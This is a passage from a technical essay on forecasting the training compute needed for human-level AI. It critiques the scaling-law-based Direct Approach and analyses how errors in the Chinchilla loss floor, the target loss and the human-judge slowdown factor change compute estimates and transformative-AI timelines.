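They also proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it, with rewards for speed and for being right about 90% of the time. Comparing the volunteers' averages with those of an ideal judge would give s, and repeating the test with several models would show whether s is constant. Liu found the comparison hard to make with real human writing, because nobody knows the true probability of a phrase that is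 possible but never occurs in the collection, and suggested using two language models as the sources instead, since their probabilities would both be known.

### Liu's Turing-test estimate

Liu presents the same method as a simplified Turing test, in which a judge reads a stream of text and decides whether it came from a person or a machine. The judge stops when the odds reach 10 to 1, after about s·ln 10/R tokens, where s is the slowdown and R is the reducible loss. With the rounded Chinchilla constants, R is 1070/C^0.154, where C is the training compute. For GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, R is 0.14 nats per token. With a slowdown of 10, GPT-4 should pass for human for about 170 tokens, or 150 words.

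A typical scientific paper has about 4,000 words, 27 times as many. Training a model to pass for human over that length would take about 2 billion times GPT-4's compute, or 4 × 10^34 operations. Assuming that GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, Liu estimates the cost at $2 × 10^16, about 200 years of world economic output. If the world spent half its output on the training run and the economy grew by 2% a year, the run would finish in 2133. Liu concludes that the first human-level AI will almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT.

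The date holds only if the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms stay at their 2023 levels for 110 years. Epoch AI uses a historical rate of algorithmic progress from computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, five years of progress would cut the cost from 200 years of world output to two. The conclusion is also too strong because the method gives only an upper bound, and competence may cost less than perfect imitation.

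Liu's estimate of the slowdown from data is more useful. In an online game called "Human or Not?", people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. They were right 60% to 70% of the time, and Liu estimates that they saw 30 to 50 tokens before guessing. Liu treats 60% accuracy as odds of 6 to 4 and 70% as odds of 7 to 3, which gives 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. An ideal judge would get 0.14 nats per token, and dividing this by Liu's figures gives a slowdown of 5 to 14, near the lower end of Epoch's range.

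This estimate is weakly supported. The bots used several models, and Liu applied GPT-4's estimated loss to all of them. Chatbots also get further training and follow instructions about how to behave, so their divergence from human chat may differ greatly from the original model's reducible loss on web text.

### Objections to the method

#### The model of the judge

Sempere's *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* calls the approach elegant and recommends publishing it, but questions several of its assumptions. One is that the slowdown is constant, since judges who knew they updated too slowly could correct for it. Sempere also suspects that people update in the wrong direction on some evidence.

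The results of "Human or Not?" support this objection. If people were merely slow, they would make the same guess as an ideal judge when the chat ended, because dividing the log-odds by 10 or 50 doesn't change which side they favour. On Liu's figures, an ideal judge would have 4 to 7 nats of evidence by then and, if the log-odds are roughly normally distributed, would be right more than 90% of the time. People were right much less often, so they must have missed or misread most of the evidence. If the model instead assumes that people notice only part of the evidence, their accuracy implies a slowdown of roughly 8 to 55, a wider and higher range than Liu's.

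Sempere also questions the assumption that the judge stops with odds close to the threshold. A model might write almost perfectly but occasionally make an obvious mistake, like the misshapen hands in some AI-generated images. The judge's confidence would then jump far past 90%.

Such mistakes can make the formula badly wrong. Suppose a model matches human writing except that once in every 10,000 tokens it produces an absurd one that no person would write. Its reducible loss is only 0.0001 nats, because the loss is measured on human text, where the absurd tokens never occur. With a slowdown of 50, the formula predicts that a person would need about 880,000 tokens to identify the model. But the person would notice the first absurd token, which would appear after about 10,000 tokens on average. Passing for human would therefore take more compute than the formula implies, so the supposed upper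 bound could be too low.

Long texts create a similar problem. The Chinchilla loss is an average over positions in a limited context window. A judge who remembers the first page of a paper can notice that the last page contradicts it, but a loss measured over short windows does not penalize the contradiction.

The slowdown also weakens the inference that a model is competent at a task because a human judge can't distinguish its text from human writing. In the worked case, an ideal judge could identify the model after 200 tokens, so the model's text still differs measurably from human writing. The inference then depends on the human judge noticing every difference that matters for the task. Requiring the model to fool an ideal judge over all 10,000 tokens would remove this assumption, but it would raise the estimate from 7 × 10^32 to about 7 × 10^43 operations.

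#### The text and the task

The target loss in Epoch's method is not the loss humans achieve when predicting tokens. Several critics misunderstood this when the method appeared, and objected that a low loss could not indicate human-level reasoning because people predict tokens worse than language models do.

A harder objection to answer is that the Chinchilla constants come from a general collection of text, but the task in question is scientific research. Training on more text unrelated to science could lower the average loss without making a model better at science. Defenders of the method agree that a scaling law for scientific text would be better, and used the Chinchilla law because it was the best available.

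Critics also doubted that imitating existing papers could lead to new discoveries, since these are not in the training text. Defenders replied that models already write original poems, and that the method tries to estimate when models can reason reliably over long texts. This only partly answers the objection, because an original poem does not have to be true. Sempere similarly doubts whether ergodicity holds for texts that report new discoveries.

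The length of a paper may also be a poor measure of the work behind it. A physical law can fit on one line yet take years of thought to find. Research also requires experiments whose results nobody can work out from existing text. Defenders of the method accepted this point, saying that it estimates when models will reason well and that the effect on science and the economy is a separate question.

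If a model can be competent without imitating humans, the true compute requirement would be lower than the estimate. Rare obvious mistakes, long-range contradictions and the need for experiments would make it higher. The estimate can therefore be called an upper bound only if the scaling law holds, the judge's slowdown is estimated correctly, and passing for human over the chosen length is enough for the task.

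### Epoch's later use of the method

Epoch AI built a forecasting model that combines the Direct Approach's compute requirement with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms. The required length has an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, based on the roughly 5,600 tokens of an average scientific paper. The slowdown has a median of 53, and Epoch describes it as perhaps the most subjective input because there is no reliable data on human judges.

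In July 2023, Epoch changed the model to account for the method giving an upper bound. The change moves every requirement closer to 10^25 operations by multiplying its distance from 10^25, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. A requirement of 10^32 becomes 10^30, and the 7 × 10^32 of the worked case becomes about 4 × 10^30. The factor of 5/7 does not follow from the theory and is a judgement about how far the bound might exceed the true requirement.

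The published version gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2029. Epoch says these outputs are not its authors' overall views. Convergence Analysis started from a version with a median of 2033 and found that requiring ten times as much text moved the median to 2057. Assuming that human judges are only two to five times slower than an ideal judge moved it to 2076, because better judges are harder to fool.

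After Epoch researchers found the errors in the original Chinchilla fit, they told Convergence Analysis they planned to update the forecasting model with the corrected constants. But the model's list of changes ends in March 2024, and its description still gives the original constants.

Epoch later built *GATE* (2025), an economic model that simulates how investment in AI leads to automation and economic growth. It links the compute used to train and run AI systems to the share of work tasks they can automate. Epoch credits Cotra's report and earlier work by the roboticist Hans Moravec as the inspiration for this link. Users of GATE can change the requirement for full automation, so drawing on Cotra does not necessarily mean that Epoch rejected the Direct Approach. Epoch states that GATE's results depend on the chosen assumptions and are not its forecasts.

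## How errors in the floor and the target change the compute estimate

An error of 0.03 nats in the floor can change a compute estimate by 15% or put the target out of reach. The effect depends on how close the target is to the floor and on whether the forecaster states the target as total or reducible loss.

### The sensitivity formula

Let L* be the target loss. The compute needed to reach it is

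C = 6·[K/(L* − E)]^(1/γ)

with K and γ calculated from the fitted constants as before. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fits this kind of one-variable curve directly to the best loss at each level of compute. Taking logarithms gives

ln C = ln 6 + (1/γ)·[ln K − ln(L* − E)]

If K and γ stay fixed, a small error dE in the floor changes the logarithm of compute by

d ln C = dE / [γ(L* − E)]

The compute estimate depends on the target and the floor, L*, only through their difference, so raising L* has the same effect as lowering the target by the same amount. An error equal to 1% of the reducible loss changes the estimate by about 6%, because 1/γ is 6.46 in Hoffmann and colleagues' published fit and 5.61 in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues.

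Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/γ) times as much compute, which is 88 times with the original constants and 49 times with the refitted ones. Near the floor, each halving lowers the loss very little. With the refitted constants, going from 1.90 to 1.86 nats almost halves the reducible loss and takes about 40 times as much compute, although 0.04 nats is only about twice the variation between random seeds.

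The sensitivity grows without limit because L* − E is in the denominator. For larger errors, the exact effect of raising the floor by Δ is to multiply compute by

[(L* − E)/(L* − E − Δ)]^(1/γ)

which becomes infinite when Δ equals the reducible loss. The refit gives E a standard error of 0.03. For a target of 1.85, moving the floor up by that amount multiplies compute by about a million, while moving it down by the same amount divides compute by only 38. If the error in E is normally distributed, there is also a 14% chance that the floor is above 1.85. The average compute requirement is then infinite, so forecasters should report a median and the probability that the target is unreachable.

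### A target stated as a total loss

Some forecasts start from a total loss, such as the loss at which benchmark scores reach the human level. The refitted constants give γ = 0.178 and K = 1,968, compared with 0.155 and 814 for the original ones. For a target of 1.90 nats, the original fit leaves a reducible loss of 1.90 − 1.6934 = 0.2066, and the refit leaves 1.90 − 1.8172 = 0.0828. The two estimates are

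original: C = 6 × (814/0.2066)^6.458 ≈ 1.0 × 10^24 operations

refit: C = 6 × (1,968/0.0828)^5.609 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 operations

The same calculation for other targets gives the following results.

| Target loss (nats per token) | Original fit (operations) | Refit (operations) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 3.1 × 10^21 | 3.9 × 10^21 | 1.3 |
| 2.00 | 7.8 × 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 3.2 |
| 1.90 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 |
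| 1.85 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^27 | 630 |
| 1.82 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^33 | 160 million |
| 1.81 | 4.0 × 10^25 | Unreachable | – |

Lowering the target loss from 1.85 to 1.81 requires less than seven times as much compute under the original fit, but under the refit no amount of compute is enough to reach 1.81.

These differences come from the fits' exponents as well as their floors. The fits agree almost exactly at 10^20 operations, where both give a best loss of 2.553 nats and nearly the same slope, but they diverge within the range of the experiments. At 3 × 10^21 operations, the largest fixed budget, the original fit gives a best loss of 2.20 and the refit 2.22, so reaching a loss of 2.20 takes 28% more compute under the refit.

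The two fits therefore match the data almost equally well, and the differences between their constants partly offset each other. If we put the refit's floor into the original fit and change nothing else, the compute estimate for a loss of 1.90 rises from 1.0 × 10^24 to 3.7 × 10^26 operations. This is about 17 times the refit's own estimate, because the refit also has a steeper exponent. The sensitivity formula treats K and γ as fixed, so it exaggerates the effect of changing the floor when the other constants change with it to keep a similar fit.

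A fairer test is to change the floor and refit everything else. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder* (2026) does this for two designs of an image-and-text model. It sets the floor to several multiples of its best estimate, refits both designs' scaling laws each time, and records the changes in the exponents and in the compute at which one design overtakes the other. It calls the results sensitivity ranges rather than confidence intervals because the procedure doesn't assign a probability to each floor.

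Leaving outliers in the data can change a compute estimate even more than switching between the two fits. When Besiroglu and colleagues kept the five runs they had excluded, the floor rose to 1.89, which is 0.01 below a target of 1.90. The published floor is rounded to two decimals, and that rounding alone means the estimate for this target could be anywhere between 3 × 10^28 and 7 × 10^30 operations. One of the squared-error fits to the Chinchilla runs puts the floor at 1.905, which is above the target, so under that fit no amount of compute would reach it.

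Recent models may already be close enough to the floor for errors in its estimate to matter in practice. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied models that read one byte at a time and put the floor at 0.593 bits per byte. The best public model scored 0.638. Reaching 0.60 would mean cutting the reducible loss by a factor of 6.7, which would take about 40,000 times that model's compute if the refit's exponent applies. If the floor were 0.57 instead, the same improvement would take about 100 times that model's compute.

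#### Comparing two designs

A floor error can also reverse a conclusion about which of two designs is better. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) repeatedly fitted a scaling law to separate samples of 128 training runs with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed well near the data, but their floors varied widely. Far enough beyond the data, comparing two such curves amounts to comparing their floors, and Lourie and colleagues consider that comparison unreliable until the loss starts to level off.

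Lourie and colleagues illustrate this with the placement of normalisation layers in a transformer, which keep its internal values on a stable scale. Pre-norm puts these layers before each main block of computation, and post-norm puts them after. When each design had its own floor, post-norm seemed to become more efficient at scales beyond those tested, but when both shared one floor, pre-norm remained more efficient. The data did not show which assumption was right, since both versions predicted the losses of larger held-out models about equally well. They favoured pre-norm, partly because it did better at the scales they had tested and was easier to tune.

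Their tuning results suggest one way the floor could come out too high. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen training settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A hurried search will therefore tend to raise the smallest models' losses most, which makes the curve appear to flatten sooner. In the earlier example with losses of 2.30, 2.20 and 2.12, raising the first loss by 0.01 moves the floor from 1.80 to 1.91. Compute estimates for a fixed total loss would then be too high.

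### A target stated as a reducible loss

In the earlier worked case of the method of Barnett and Besiroglu, the target was a reducible loss of 0.0088 nats, for a model that has to pass for human over 10,000 tokens. The floor then drops out of the formula, leaving

original: C = 6 × (814/0.0088)^6.458 ≈ 7 × 10^32 operations

refit: C = 6 × (1,968/0.0088)^5.609 ≈ 6 × 10^30 operations

The correction raises the compute estimate for a total loss of 1.90 by a factor of 21, but it lowers this estimate by a factor of about 117.

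At 10^20 operations, the two fits agree on the total loss, but 0.860 nats of it is reducible under the original fit and 0.736 under the refit. Reaching 0.0088 nats means cutting the reducible loss by a factor of 98 under the original fit and 84 under the refit. That difference accounts for a factor of 2.4 in compute, and the difference in exponents accounts for the remaining factor of 49. Both curves have the same slope at 10^20 operations, so the refit, which has less reducible loss, must lose a larger share of it with each increase in compute.

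A higher floor makes existing models look closer to perfect imitation and makes the remaining gap close faster. But if the target is a total loss near the floor, raising the floor also brings it much closer to the target, which outweighs this advantage. To reach a loss of 1.90 under the refit, the loss above the floor has to fall from 0.736 nats to 0.083, a factor of 8.9. Under the original fit, it has to fall from 0.860 to 0.207, a factor of 4.2.

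Convergence Analysis found the same effect in forecasts of transformative AI. It ran Epoch's code with the original constants, the refitted ones, and those from the refit that kept the five outliers. The refit gave earlier dates than the original constants, and keeping the outliers gave much earlier dates. For the target of 0.0088 nats, keeping the outliers lowers the compute requirement further, to about 4 × 10^29 operations. But for a total loss of 1.90, it raises the requirement to at least a thousand times that of the standard refit.

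#### Exponents need an anchor

For a reducible-loss target, uncertainty in the fit affects the compute estimate almost entirely through the exponent. Changing an exponent without changing its coefficient can easily exaggerate this uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* assigns separate normal distributions to the four constants A, B, α and β, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for each exponent, and lists no uncertainty for E.

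Lowering β from 0.28 to 0.23 in that model, with B fixed, raises the compute needed for 0.0088 nats by a factor of about 6,500. It also raises the loss added by training on only 10^11 tokens from 0.34 to 1.21 nats, which contradicts the losses of models that developers have already trained. If we hold the best loss at 10^20 operations fixed, the same change in β raises the compute by a factor of 33.

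*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) makes the same point about estimates of how much algorithmic improvements have reduced the compute needed for training. Its central estimate is a 3,360-fold reduction at 2023 compute budgets. When the study varied the exponent but held the loss at 10^16 operations to its measured value, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. Holding the coefficient fixed instead gave a much wider range.

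The study used a fixed floor of 1.9 and found that other reasonable values had little effect on its exponents, as we should expect from small training runs. When the height and slope of the curve are fixed, an error in the floor changes the exponent by a fraction roughly equal to the error divided by the reducible loss. At 10^17 operations, the refit gives about 2.5 nats of reducible loss, so an error of 0.1 in the floor changes the exponent by only 4%. But over the long extrapolation to the target of 0.0088 nats, that 4% changes the compute estimate by a factor of nearly three.

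Epoch's description also gives A as 306, while Hoffmann and colleagues give 406.4. Using 306 lowers the requirement for 0.0088 nats by a factor of about 2.3, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

### A floor above the true entropy

The compute estimate still depends on the floor, E, when we use the reducible loss instead of the total loss. The reducible loss equals the KL divergence between human text and the model's distribution only if E is the entropy of human text, as Barnett and Besiroglu assume. This divergence is what makes the model's writing distinguishable from a human's. They conclude that a model would need infinite compute to match human writing perfectly, but could come arbitrarily close.

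Suppose instead that the loss levels off at E because of a limit that all the models share, such as their context window, and that the true entropy is lower by a gap g. The KL divergence is then the reducible loss plus g. However much compute the developer uses, it stays above g, so the number of tokens that a judge needs has a ceiling:

k < 1.758·s / g

Here s is the slowdown factor and 1.758 is the constant for 90% confidence. With a gap of 0.05 nats, an ideal judge needs at most about 35 tokens. A human judge with a slowdown of 50 needs at most about 1,760 tokens, less than a third of an average scientific paper. The table shows how the forecast and the outcome would differ for the human judge under the refitted constants.

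| Training compute (operations) | Tokens needed if E is the entropy | Tokens needed with a gap of 0.05 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 930 | 610 |
| 10^28 | 3,200 | 1,100 |
| 10^31 | 11,000 | 1,500 |
| 10^34 | 37,000 | 1,700 |

The model passes the 10,000-token mark shortly before 10^31 operations in the second column and never passes it in the third, even though the loss measurements would look the same in both cases.

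The 10,000-token target is reachable only if the gap is smaller than 0.0088 nats, or about 0.5% of the floor. No existing estimate of the entropy is close to that precise. On the August 2026 web pages, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' range extends 0.057 nats per byte below their central floor, or about 0.27 nats per token. For the byte-level models, their sensitivity check covers only floors at or above the central value, from 0.593 to 0.638 bits per byte.

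Misestimating the floor is less serious than having a permanent gap. If noise in the fit makes E too high, larger models will eventually go below it, and the target is still reachable with more compute. Lowering the refit's floor by one standard error, and adjusting the exponent to match the same losses at 10^20 operations, raises the compute required for 0.0088 nats by a factor of 3.5. Scaling the same kind of model cannot close a permanent gap. A longer context window or a better architecture might, but the forecast would then need a new scaling law.

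### A target far from the floor

Errors in the floor have little effect on the compute estimate for the human predictor loss, because that loss is far above the floor. For example, if the human predictor loss is 3.0 nats per token, which is lower than the token experiments suggest, the original fit gives a requirement of 6.7 × 10^18 operations and the refit gives 7.0 × 10^18. The two floors differ by 0.12 nats, but the estimates differ by only 4%, because both fits describe the same runs and this loss is within the range those runs cover.

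Errors in the human loss have a larger effect. In the test by Shlegeris and colleagues, their estimator was up to 0.5 bits (0.35 nats) too low. If the true human loss were 3.35 nats instead of 3.0, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of about 4 to 5. If it were 2.65, the requirement would rise by a factor of 7 to 8.

Even raising the target from 3.0 to 4.5 nats lowers the refit's compute estimate by a factor of only about 100. At a target of 1.85 nats, a floor error of 0.03 nats can change the estimate by a much larger factor. The estimate of the compute needed to match human prediction is therefore the most robust of these, although we can infer little from it about the compute needed for human-level work.

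### An error budget

The table compares the sources of error for the three kinds of target. Each entry is the factor by which the compute estimate could rise or fall. The entries use the refitted constants, except in rows that compare the two fits.

| Source of error | Total loss of 1.90 | Reducible loss of 0.0088 | Human predictor loss of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, ±0.03, with the exponent adjusting | 3 to 6 | 3.5 | 1.02 |
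| Exponent γ, ±0.007, with the floor fixed | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Choice between the two Chinchilla fits | 21 | 117 | 1.04 |
| Human target | 8 to 31 | 44,000 | 4 to 7 |
| Slowdown factor | Not used | 13,000 | Not used |
| Permanent gap of 0.05 nats between floor and entropy | No effect | Unreachable | No effect |

The first two rows hold the best loss at 10^20 operations fixed. The 0.007 change in γ comes from the published standard errors of α and β, assuming those errors are independent. Moving the floor by one standard error along the valley also changes γ by almost exactly 0.007, so the two rows largely reflect the same uncertainty and their effects on the compute estimate should not be multiplied together.

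The errors in the human target have a different source in each column. For the total loss of 1.90, the table assumes a 2% error in the average token length used to convert the target from bits per character, which shifts the target by 0.038 nats. For the reducible loss, the range comes from Epoch's 15th and 85th percentiles for the length over which a model must pass for human, measured from the median. The slowdown row uses the same percentiles. For human prediction, the error is the 0.35 nats from the estimator test.

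When the target loss is near the floor, errors in the floor and the target change the compute estimate most, followed by errors in the exponent. An error of a given size has the same effect in the floor as in the target. The factor of 3 to 6 from uncertainty in the floor assumes that the formula and the choice of runs are right, and other reasonable choices make a loss of 1.90 unreachable. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that fits that matched the data equally well differed by factors of 14 to 146 in compute, a range that includes the factor of 21 between the two Chinchilla fits.

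For human prediction, the order is reversed. The target matters most, the exponent changes the estimate by about 10%, and the floor hardly matters.

For a reducible loss, the required length and the slowdown add far more uncertainty to the compute estimate than the choice of fit does. Barnett and Besiroglu also expected the required length to be a larger source of uncertainty than the scaling law. If the errors are independent, their orders of magnitude combine as the square root of the sum of squares. The length contributes 4.6 orders of magnitude in each direction, the slowdown 4.1, and the choice of fit 2.1, for a total of about 6.5. Eliminating the uncertainty in the fit would reduce the total only to 6.2, while measuring the slowdown to within a factor of two would reduce it to 5.4. The calculation leaves out the possibility of a permanent gap, which has no finite size in orders of magnitude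 and needs a separate probability.
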